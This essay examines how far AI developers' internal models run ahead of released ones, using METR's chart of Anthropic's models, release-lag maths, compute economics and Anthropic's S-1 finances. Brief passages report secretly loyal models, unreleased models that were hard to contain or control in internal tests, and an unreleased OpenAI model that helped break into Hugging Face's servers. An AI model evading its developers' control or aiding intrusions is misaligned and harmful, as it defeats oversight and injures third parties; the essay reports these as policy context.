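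Davidson and colleagues conclude that several independent parties should have access to the most powerful AI. Their argument applies even if leaders restrict access for good reasons, because they could be tempted to misuse it later. They also describe the danger of a model that is openly loyal to an institution's leader or secretly loyal to someone else. Selling a model with a secret loyalty wouldn't remove that loyalty and might spread it.

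The third step is the most uncertain. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). While two rival developers have models of about the same strength, neither has exclusive access to that level of capability, whether or not it sells its model to the public. Public access would matter much more if one developer used AI research to get far ahead.

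Even then, a sale would only partly equalise power. Customers might get a restricted version, and the developer could already have a better model by then. The developer may also have the computing capacity to run far more copies. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and few customers could afford to match that. The developer can also cut off API access, so outsiders may lose the tool in the kind of conflict they would want it for.

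Open weights would solve this last problem, but they make misuse harder to prevent. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards after publishing a model's weights.

Misuse is the most serious objection to giving everyone equal tools. Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Defenders would get the same abilities, but they may not be able to use them as quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's example of an engineered disease, AI could help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answers that it is also dangerous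 to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. His point is a good reason not to leave the best models with one company, but it doesn't make it safe to give everyone a model that can help design a disease.

The risk of misuse is a decisive reason against unrestricted public release of models with the most dangerous abilities. It is a much weaker reason to withhold information about them, because a description of what a model can do is far less useful to an attacker than the model itself. Audits can provide much of the information that would come from a release, but they don't give a hospital or a rival researcher a model to work with.

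A developer can compromise by giving access to a chosen group, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, its limited release of Mythos Preview. This let some defenders prepare before attackers had a similar model. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and *The coup that arrived early* object that a few private organisations still decide who gets the tools. Adding partners makes access less exclusive, but they may be reluctant to act against Anthropic because it selects them and can drop them.

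The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a broader arrangement, in which developers would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored API access to every model still in internal use. This would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and the developer's safety claims. The author once feared that openness would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. Attackers would find it harder to get access than after a public release, and the researchers could study a model that the developer never sells. But the researchers could use the model only to look for faults and do safety research, so the developer would still be the only one using it to build the next model.

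## How far internal models run ahead of released ones

Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's staff could use models that were on average about two months ahead of those on public sale. This estimate comes from a single chart METR published in November and covers only Anthropic, but it gives a rough idea of how much outsiders miss when a developer uses its models before selling them.

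### METR's chart of Anthropic's models

The chart appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asks whether AI is speeding up the company's research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks starting August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

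Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The chart is one of the few pieces of METR's evidence that outsiders can examine.

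It shows scores for Anthropic's public models and for several internal snapshots, which are versions of a model from some stage of its development. One is an early version of Mythos Preview, and others are labeled only by number, such as Model 2 and Model 4.

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A plain average would be misleading, because developers don't run every model on the same tests, and they replace old tests once models have mastered them. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. In a common form of the method, the formula is:

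expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. With enough overlapping results, a computer can find the values that best fit all the scores. Those values allow comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists this tolerance for missing results as an advantage of the method.

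Anthropic uses the same method but adds its own internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those on the public index. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview system card a day after publishing it to make the two indexes' names easier to tell apart.

METR dated each internal snapshot by when most Anthropic employees could use it. This date is close to the start of the release lag, and it excludes the weeks when only the team training a model has access. But an early snapshot can be much weaker than the finished model. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public index, found that the version of Mythos Preview Anthropic gave to partners in April was much better at hacking than an early internal version. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview in February, but it was not yet the one that worried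 the company in April.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that including the internal snapshots raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz also argues that the snapshots rule out the possibility, which the public models alone leave open, that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. If this is right, people who can see only released models will underestimate how quickly Anthropic is moving.

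### What a gap of five points means

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February, when the early Mythos Preview snapshot appeared, to late September, when Model 4 did. The capability gap averaged about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 if the calculation accounts for Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of Fable 5. The withdrawal lasted only about two weeks of the seven months, so the gap must have grown by several points while customers were back on older models. Brinton wants to limit developers to publicly released models for their own AI research, but the calculation doesn't depend on that proposal.

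A point on the index is meaningful only relative to the speed of progress. Anthropic's recent models have gained about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on METR's data. At that rate, a 5-point gain takes about two months. It would have taken nearly four months before the acceleration, when progress was a little over half as fast.

On Anthropic's chart from April, Mythos Preview was roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best generally available model at the time. The average gap between internal and released models was more than half as large as that improvement, which led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners.

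The gap can also be expressed in time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The public Epoch index predicts time horizons well, and a steady rise on the index corresponds to repeated doublings of the horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Two months of progress at that pace multiplies the horizon by about 1.5. If the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours, the internal one would have a horizon of about 40. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's models may not follow the general trend exactly.

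When the lead is two months, customers are still buying something close to the developer's best model, but some negotiations take longer than that. Anthropic took almost three months to settle the dispute over Fable 5's data retention rule, and by then its staff were already using Model 2 heavily.

The gap varies considerably around the average, widening when staff get a new model and narrowing when the public does. Model 2 and a snapshot called Model 3 Early each have the same date on the chart as a public model, and dprkay found that they were only 1.6 to 1.7 points better, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay infers from the shared dates that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The gap also varies among outside users. In April and May, it was much smaller for a partner with access to Mythos Preview than for an ordinary API customer.

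These figures are imprecise. dprkay points out that the error bars are very large, so a difference of 1.6 points could be noise. The index also changes. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for previous launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that almost all the older models' scores had shifted slightly.

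The choice of benchmarks matters more than these small shifts. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it on the existing trend on the public index, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The essay's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores of the public index. The 5-point gap may therefore be mostly a gap in coding and agentic work. These skills matter most for speeding up AI research, so Anthropic's index is probably the better guide here, even if it exaggerates the difference a typical customer would notice.

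The index also measures how good each model is, but not how much a company can run it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more computing power than the public does.

### Why a shorter lag can hide a wider gap

Outsiders have usually measured the lead of a developer's internal models over its released ones in months, because they can see launch dates but not internal test scores. GPT-4 finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023.

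Anthropic's early record is vaguer. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, but he did not specify whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the improved one released that October. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version and six to nine if he meant the October one.

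The delays of 2026 look shorter than GPT-4's, partly because they are measured from a later stage of development. Anthropic's staff had wide use of Mythos Preview for six weeks before selected partners got it, and for fifteen weeks before Fable 5 brought a model of that class to the public. These periods start when staff could widely use the model, while the GPT-4 figure starts at the end of pretraining, when OpenAI still had months of further training and testing to do. There is no clear evidence that developers as a group now hold their models back for more or less time than they used to.

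As progress speeds up, a fixed lag means a wider gap, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. If time horizons double every d months and the lag is L months, the internal model's horizon is longer than the public one's by a factor of

2^(L/d)

METR estimated in early 2025 that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a three-month lag made the internal model's horizon about 1.35 times as long as the released model's. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same lag makes it about 1.8 times as long.

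| Release lag | Factor if horizons double every 7 months | Factor if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| 2 months | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| 7 months | 2.00 | 3.85 |

A developer that cut its lag from seven months to 3.6 while the doubling time fell by the same amount would still have a twofold gap, but it would seem much more open to an outsider watching launch dates. A rule that set a maximum lag in months would allow a wider gap every time progress sped up. The formula assumes smooth progress, so it describes a typical gap and can be well off on a particular day, especially just before or after a launch.

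Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the lag between internal and released models to grow. A public release needs classifiers, a user interface, secure arrangements with cloud partners and extra training for things like slide design, none of which helps a developer's own researchers.

Whether the gap keeps widening depends on whether progress keeps speeding up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the Anthropic project, thinks progress could keep speeding up, and very quickly. Better models come from more training compute and better methods. If compute is still growing at the same rate but overall progress is twice as fast, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. If compute and methods had contributed equally before, methods would now have to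 improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so speeding up their work doesn't speed up their results by the same amount. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, speeding up methods two to three times requires speeding up labour by about the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. If better models make researchers faster still, the doubling time will continue to fall, and a lag of a few weeks could eventually matter as much as a lag of months does now.

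The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training models to reason at length before answering as OpenAI did a year earlier. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced such models, and then stayed at about the new rate. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in its public models on the ordinary Epoch index. If so, the capability gap for a given lag has grown once and may stay at its new size.

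METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't check them against nostalgebraist's account. When METR included models from every developer in its analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Either way, a gap measured at Anthropic is weak evidence about the gap at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

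### Models that never go on sale

A release lag can be measured only once the developer releases the model. Any average of past lags therefore leaves out the models that a company never releases, which are the ones that matter most for internal-only use.

The best-documented example is Model 2, described in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. On this account, Anthropic was not holding back a finished product. Staff could still use Model 2 heavily, because a model can be useful for research without the work needed to make it fit to sell.

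The small gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points that dprkay found for Model 2 fits Anthropic's description. But the company was less confident about the model's risks than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15. By then, most of Anthropic's employees had been able to use Model 4 for over a month.

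More recent accounts suggest a much larger gap. On November 24, Mills reported in Axios that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. Some of their abilities are publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof he presented of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

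"Far more powerful" is hard to reconcile with an average lead of two months. The gap may have widened after September, when Brinton's calculation ends. The sources may also have meant models that only a few researchers could use, which METR's dating method would leave out. Or a modest lead on an index of many benchmarks may come with a much larger lead on the hardest problems, where a slightly better model can succeed at something its predecessor never could. The sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, so their description can't replace the 5-point estimate, but it is a good reason not to assume that the estimate still holds.

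Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute the gap in the reply that Mills published. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The company had delayed pretraining a recent model to do more security work. Delaying pretraining slows down the internal model as well as the product. If a developer postpones only the release, its staff can keep using the model to build the next one, which widens the gap.

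## When a developer gains by not selling its best model

A developer can sell a model and use it for research at the same time, because it can run as many copies as it has chips for. But chips that are serving customers aren't available for research, so the developer has to decide how much of its computing capacity to give customers. It also has to decide whether to offer them its newest model or an older one. These decisions are separate, because a developer that uses most of its chips for research may still have good reason to sell its best model on the rest.

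### Dividing the chips

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, argues that the main cost of serving an AI customer is giving up other uses of the chips. After Microsoft's cloud growth disappointed investors, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said growth would have passed 40 per cent if cloud customers had got all the AI chips that came online over two quarters. Microsoft had used many of them for its own products and researchers instead.

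OpenAI made a similar choice when it dropped its video generator Sora and its web browser Atlas. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered them good products but wanted the chips and staff for general-purpose AI, scientific discovery and computing infrastructure, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an August interview.

If a developer earns a margin of $8 when one chip serves customers for an hour, and an hour of research on the same chip is worth $4 to it, it gains more by serving customers. These numbers are invented because developers don't publish the real ones. The first hours of research are worth more than later ones, so a developer would normally do some of each. As its models get better at research, each hour of research becomes worth more, and the developer shifts chips from customers to research.

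Outsiders can't observe r, which is partly a guess about future profits, but a developer's own use of AI gives a hint. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. If customers would have bought that capacity, OpenAI was treating the research as worth at least as much as the lost sales.

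A developer also loses less revenue by turning away some customers than others. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, estimates that a 36-hour research run used 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices. A subscriber making full use of a $200 monthly plan would use about $125 worth of tokens in the same 36 hours but pay only about $10 for that time. A developer that is short of chips therefore has more reason to limit heavy subscribers than to limit firms that pay for every token.

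### The new model or the old one

A chip that serves customers can run either the new model or an older one. Suppose the new model earns $10 an hour and the old one $7. Selling the new one also helps rivals, which can copy some of its abilities or use it to build competing products, and suppose this costs the developer $2 for every hour it sells. Calling this loss L, the rule is:

sell the new model if m(new) − m(old) > L

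Selling the new model brings in an extra $3 an hour but costs the developer $2 by helping rivals, for a net gain of $1 an hour. Research is still worth $4 an hour, so serving customers is the better use of the chip whichever model it runs. The developer would keep the new model internal if its margin fell below $9, if the old model's margin rose above $8, or if the loss to rivals rose above $3.

The comparison has to be per chip-hour because a model with a higher price may also need more computing power. Anthropic charged Mythos Preview's selected users five times as much as it charged for Claude Opus 4.6. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) infers from this that the new model put a far heavier load on Anthropic's computers. If it needed five times as many chip-hours for the same work, Anthropic would have earned roughly no extra margin per chip-hour.

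The loss to rivals who copy a model is harder to estimate. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Thompson points out in Stratechery that cheap copies can take a developer's customers and also make chips more useful to everyone else, so the developer has to pay more for computing capacity.

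A rival can also be a good customer. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude while developing its own models. That spending adds to Anthropic's margin, but any help Claude gives Meta's engineers adds to the loss. Anthropic can reduce the loss by limiting what Fable 5 will do for AI developers, though each limit makes the product less valuable to some buyers.

Much of the loss from releasing a model doesn't depend on how much the developer sells, because a distiller needs only a small share of the traffic. Suppose release helps rivals enough to cost the developer $2 billion. If the developer sells a billion chip-hours, the loss is $2 an hour, as in the example. If research becomes so valuable that the developer moves half of those chips from customers to research, the same $2 billion comes to $4 an hour, which is more than the extra $3 an hour from selling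 the new model. A rise in the value of research can therefore lead the developer to stop selling the new model, even though r doesn't appear in the rule.

### What customers can take away

Customers who would settle for the old model have less leverage than the full amount they spend. If they would pay $10 for the new model and $7 for the old one, a developer that withholds the new model loses only $3 from them. That $3 is their leverage over the best model, and it is enough to get the model released only while the other costs of release are below $3.

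Customers would have more leverage if they refused to buy anything until the developer released the new model. Suppose the loss to rivals is $3.50 an hour, so that the developer gains 50 cents an hour by withholding the model. If the chips had no other use, each hour of lost business would cost the developer $7, and it would do better to release the model once more than one customer in 14 had left. If it could use the freed chips for research worth $4 an hour, each lost hour would cost only $3, and more than one customer in six would have to leave. If the research were worth $6 an hour, more than half would have to leave. A model that is better at research therefore weakens a boycott, even if customers pay as much as before.

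This treats all customers alike, but some may have no use for the old model. A firm looking for obscure security flaws, for example, may pay nothing if the developer withholds the new model, so its whole bill for the new model counts towards the extra margin from selling it. Customers like this have little power to bargain over terms, but they give a developer the most reason to sell its best model to somebody.

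### Whether research will crowd out sales

Patel expects the benefits of releasing the best model to shrink and the drawbacks to grow. He thinks the benefits will shrink because a developer would earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of today's AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing an estimate, from a leaked investor letter, that Anthropic's staff account for about a third of all Claude use. Patel thinks of such developers as companies that are pursuing recursive self-improvement and "happen to be serving users on the way".

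This is mostly an argument that r will rise. If it does, customers will get fewer chips, but the developer can still earn an extra $3 an hour by running the new model on the chips that still serve them. A rise in r is therefore not enough to support Patel's conclusion, but the fixed costs of a release can fill the gap. These include the help a release gives rivals, as well as the classifiers, user interface and other preparation that a public release needs. If fewer chips serve customers, there are fewer sales to pay for this preparation. The engineers who do it could also be working on the next model, so their time becomes more valuable as research speeds up.

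But AI might also make the preparation cheaper. A model that can do a large share of a developer's research can probably write much of a user interface and help test a classifier, even if people still have to approve the result. Patel's argument is stronger on the direction of r than on the cost of preparation.

How far r rises depends on how much a developer gains by getting ahead. Liberty raises the question of whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to competitors. If each internal model helps a developer build the next one before rivals match the last, a small lead can renew itself and the gain may be enormous. If rivals catch up in a few weeks, being first is worth much less, and this year's sales are more attractive by comparison.

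OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra gives some support to both possibilities. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding tool Codex, said Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available to outsiders. Work went so much faster that OpenAI brought some product plans forward by about six months. It still put Astra on sale. Within days, it announced that roughly 10,000 agents running at once on a model "significantly more capable" than Astra had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

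A developer in this position has less to lose by selling its previous best model once it has a better one, because rivals who learn from the older model will still be behind. It can keep releasing better products every few months without ever selling its best. Customers would see steady progress and might have little to complain about. The calculation supports delaying releases more than stopping them altogether, because waiting reduces the loss to rivals while a newly released model still earns extra margin.

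### What competition does

In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, Alex Kantrowitz also thinks developers may withhold their best models, but his reasons are hard to reconcile with Patel's. Patel expects a great reward for whoever gets furthest ahead, whereas Kantrowitz starts by observing that competition from many developers, including Chinese open-weight developers and large companies that can afford low profits, has made it harder to charge much for being ahead.

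Kantrowitz argues that a developer's best strategy depends on the size of its lead. If one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several developers are about equal, models become cheap, so they should sell products built with the models instead. A developer with a narrow lead, as Kantrowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have, may do best to keep its best model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't build with older models. Many of those competitors would be its own API customers.

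In the calculation, the profits these competitors would take are part of the loss to rivals. If those profits raise the loss from $2 to $4 an hour, the developer gains $1 an hour by withholding the model. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* gives a practical reason to expect such a loss. Businesses like coding tools such as Cursor partly because they can switch models without retraining their staff. If the developer doesn't sell its model, Cursor can't offer it, and some of Cursor's users may move to the developer's own tool.

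The plan works only if the developer can finish and sell its product before a competitor can buy an equally good model from somebody else. In METR's data, Anthropic's internal models were on average about two months ahead of its public ones, and a rival's models may have been less than two months behind the internal ones. AI speeds up product development, as Sottiaux's account suggests, but it does so for rivals too. With five or six developers near the frontier, only one has to sell its best model to spoil the plan for the others.

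Kantrowitz concedes that withholding the best models would probably "demolish" a developer's API revenue, which would be a problem for a company about to sell shares to the public. But customers will keep buying an older model unless a rival offers a better one at a similar price, in which case they may leave quickly.

This is the basis of the opposite argument, that competition forces developers to release their best models. A model that earned $7 an hour last month may earn $3 after a rival undercuts it, and the developer then has much more to gain by selling the new one. A rival that already has an equally good model also has less to learn from the new one, so the loss from selling it is smaller. More invented figures show how the result changes:

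| Situation | New model's margin | Old model's margin | Loss to rivals | Gain from selling the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 | $7 | $2 | $1 |
| Cheap rivals undercut the old model | $9 | $3 | $2 | $4 |
| A rival matches the new model | $5 | $2 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| The developer has products to protect | $10 | $7 | $4 | −$1 |
| Customers are content with cheaper models | $6 | $5 | $2 | −$1 |

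Competition pushes a developer to release its best model when customers will still pay noticeably more for it, so having many rivals at the frontier is not enough by itself. If an older model is good enough for most of their work, the extra margin disappears, and even a modest loss to rivals from releasing the new model is a reason to withhold it.

Recent prices provide evidence for both effects. *A Change in AI Strategy*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), cites data from Ramp, which tracks business spending. In these data, token use rose 50 per cent after July while prices fell 41 per cent. If both figures cover the same purchases, total spending fell about 11 per cent. OpenAI cut the price of one model, Luna, by more than 80 per cent. Cuts like this reduce what a developer can earn from an old model, which favours releasing a new one.

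But frontier models' share of tokens also fell, from 53 per cent in August to the mid-40s, as companies that could do without the best models made smaller and cheaper ones their default. Frontier models' share of spending was probably higher, because they usually cost more per token. Altman said in July that almost all the returns in AI were at the frontier, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), a Chinese transcript. He has an interest in saying so because he sells frontier models, but the continued high demand for them makes it unlikely that the extra margin is already close to zero.

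A developer can also keep its customers by selling them another company's model. OpenAI has arranged with the computing company Baseten to resell open-weight models, and Elon Musk has said that the Grok assistant will use the best model for each task, even if another company made it. Tunguz recommends the strategy because the developer takes a share of the sale without paying to run the model. Reselling also frees the developer's own chips for research. If such resales grow, a developer will have less need to release its best model to keep customers.

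### Misuse and public anger

Buyers might misuse a model, which gives its developer another reason not to sell it. The employees who spoke to Mills would give this risk a lot of weight. Their employers will bear only part of the harm, through lawsuits, new regulation or damage to their reputations, because most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would have no dealings with the developer.

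By contrast, a developer bears the full loss when rivals learn from its model, although customers may benefit from the cheaper products that result. Its own interests may therefore lead it to sell a model that the public would be safer without, or to keep one for internal use mainly to protect its profits.

Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability. Stratechery's Thompson accepted that such models could be dangerous but noted that Anthropic was already short of chips for its customers, and that wider access would have worsened the shortage. Withholding the model also made it harder to distil, which helped Anthropic keep its prices up.

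The critic Gary Marcus draws a harsher conclusion in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. Because Anthropic later released a model of the same class with added safeguards, he thinks it played up the danger to get attention, and he compares the episode to OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 in 2019. But Anthropic had reason to change its decision even if its original worry was sincere. The safeguards reduced the risk of misuse, and OpenAI had been finishing a similar model, so Anthropic had less to gain by waiting. These facts fit a company that cared about safety or one that cared about revenue, and probably one that cared about both.

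Patel also expects public anger to make releases riskier. AI may begin to do some office jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If every new model then seems to threaten another group of workers, a developer may worry that a release will provoke the government, while internal research attracts less attention.

That is a plausible incentive as long as the research stays out of the news. The model that OpenAI never meant to release still helped break into Hugging Face's servers, and the public learned about it after the damage. Keeping a model internal makes a backlash less likely at first, but people may be angrier about a model they discover through the harm it caused than about one they can buy.

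### Reasons to keep selling

Revenue helps pay for the next model, and whether a developer could replace that revenue depends on its finances. Altman uses the link between revenue and new models to explain why distillation isn't among his ten greatest worries. According to 虎嗅网, he expects better models to attract more use, and the income from that use to pay for training still better ones. If OpenAI's sales reached trillions of dollars, it could afford that training with only a modest profit margin.

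If any release causes most of the loss to rivals, larger sales make that loss easier to bear. The argument is weaker for a developer with fewer customers, or one that has moved most of its chips to research. Altman also admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's coming models.

Selling a model may help a company recruit, though probably only modestly. Researchers can see people using their work, and applicants can judge the company by what it has released. But Safe Superintelligence attracted researchers while promising to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, and early use of an unreleased model could itself be a reason to join a developer.

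User feedback is a better reason for a general release, though a developer may be able to get it without one. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), Altman praised Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, for building software himself and giving OpenAI unusually precise comments on its products and models. Altman considered him almost unique in this among the heads of large companies. If the most useful comments come from so few people, a developer could invite them to test a model and keep it from everyone else.

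A small group of testers is less likely to find problems that arise only when many people use a model in ordinary life. According to 虎嗅网, Altman argues that real use, incident reports and repeated correction make AI safer than trying to foresee everything in a laboratory, and cites OpenAI's experience with a billion ChatGPT users. This gives a developer good reason to sell models meant for the public. The argument is less relevant to a model meant for AI research, because the developer's own staff will use it and can report its faults.

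Altman has also said that OpenAI shouldn't hoard its best AI. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he told the podcast Invest Like The Best in July. He called the concentration of power through AI terrifying and criticised people who use real dangers as a reason to let a small group decide for everyone. He repeated his worry about concentrated power in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He also said that OpenAI wanted to provide a platform for other companies rather than build every application itself, which is the opposite of the strategy Kantrowitz describes.

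These statements would make it embarrassing for OpenAI to stop selling frontier models, and they fit its commercial interest in having many customers. They don't commit the company to release its models by any particular date. About six weeks after the July interview, its researchers were using the unreleased model that solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Altman had also said in July that AI companies might have to adjust their pace so that society could prepare for models with new abilities. A developer can sincerely want everyone to have its best model and still let only its own researchers use it until it thinks the rest of the world is ready.

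## Whether a developer can do without its customers' money

In mid-2026, Anthropic had enough cash to continue its research at the pace of the previous six months for almost seven years without selling anything. The same cash would cover only about a year and a half of the payments it has promised, mostly for computing. Anthropic could therefore withstand losing some sales, but it can't stop selling altogether unless someone else pays for the computing.

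Outsiders can work out whether a developer can do without its customers' money if it sells shares to the American public, because it has to publish its accounts first. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, updated the figures in November, and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. About 80 per cent of that revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these businesses can use less, or end their contracts, with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future revenue.

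Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering discounts to firms that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A firm that signs can't cancel or threaten to leave until the contract ends, so it has the most leverage while it is still negotiating.

Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the same six months. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research and development and describes all of it as computing and infrastructure, which is probably a mistake. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts all computing and infrastructure costs at 55 per cent of revenue, or about $9 billion, some of which went on serving customers. The $9.7 billion is more likely to be all research spending, including salaries. Computing for research would then be around $6.5 billion.

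Research still cost far more than serving customers, but that spending doesn't measure how much Anthropic uses its internal models. Research computing includes training runs, many for models the company will sell, and experiments that may not involve a finished model. Patel estimates that staff account for about a third of all Claude use, or half as much as everyone else combined. If their use cost the same per token as customers' use, a rough guess is that it came to about $1.2 billion, an eighth of research spending. The true figure could be much higher, because researchers may use larger models than customers do.

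Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are much larger than its costs so far. Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. By November 10 the total for all purchases and leases was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

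Anthropic must pay much of this even if it doesn't use the computers. But it doesn't have to pay for computers that never arrive, because it pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

### How long the cash would last

*AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The company had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding, so it still had most of their money. Most of the cash was new, since financing had brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year.

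Dividing the cash by a year's research spending gives the time it would last with no sales:

131.7 ÷ (2 × 9.7) ≈ 6.8 years

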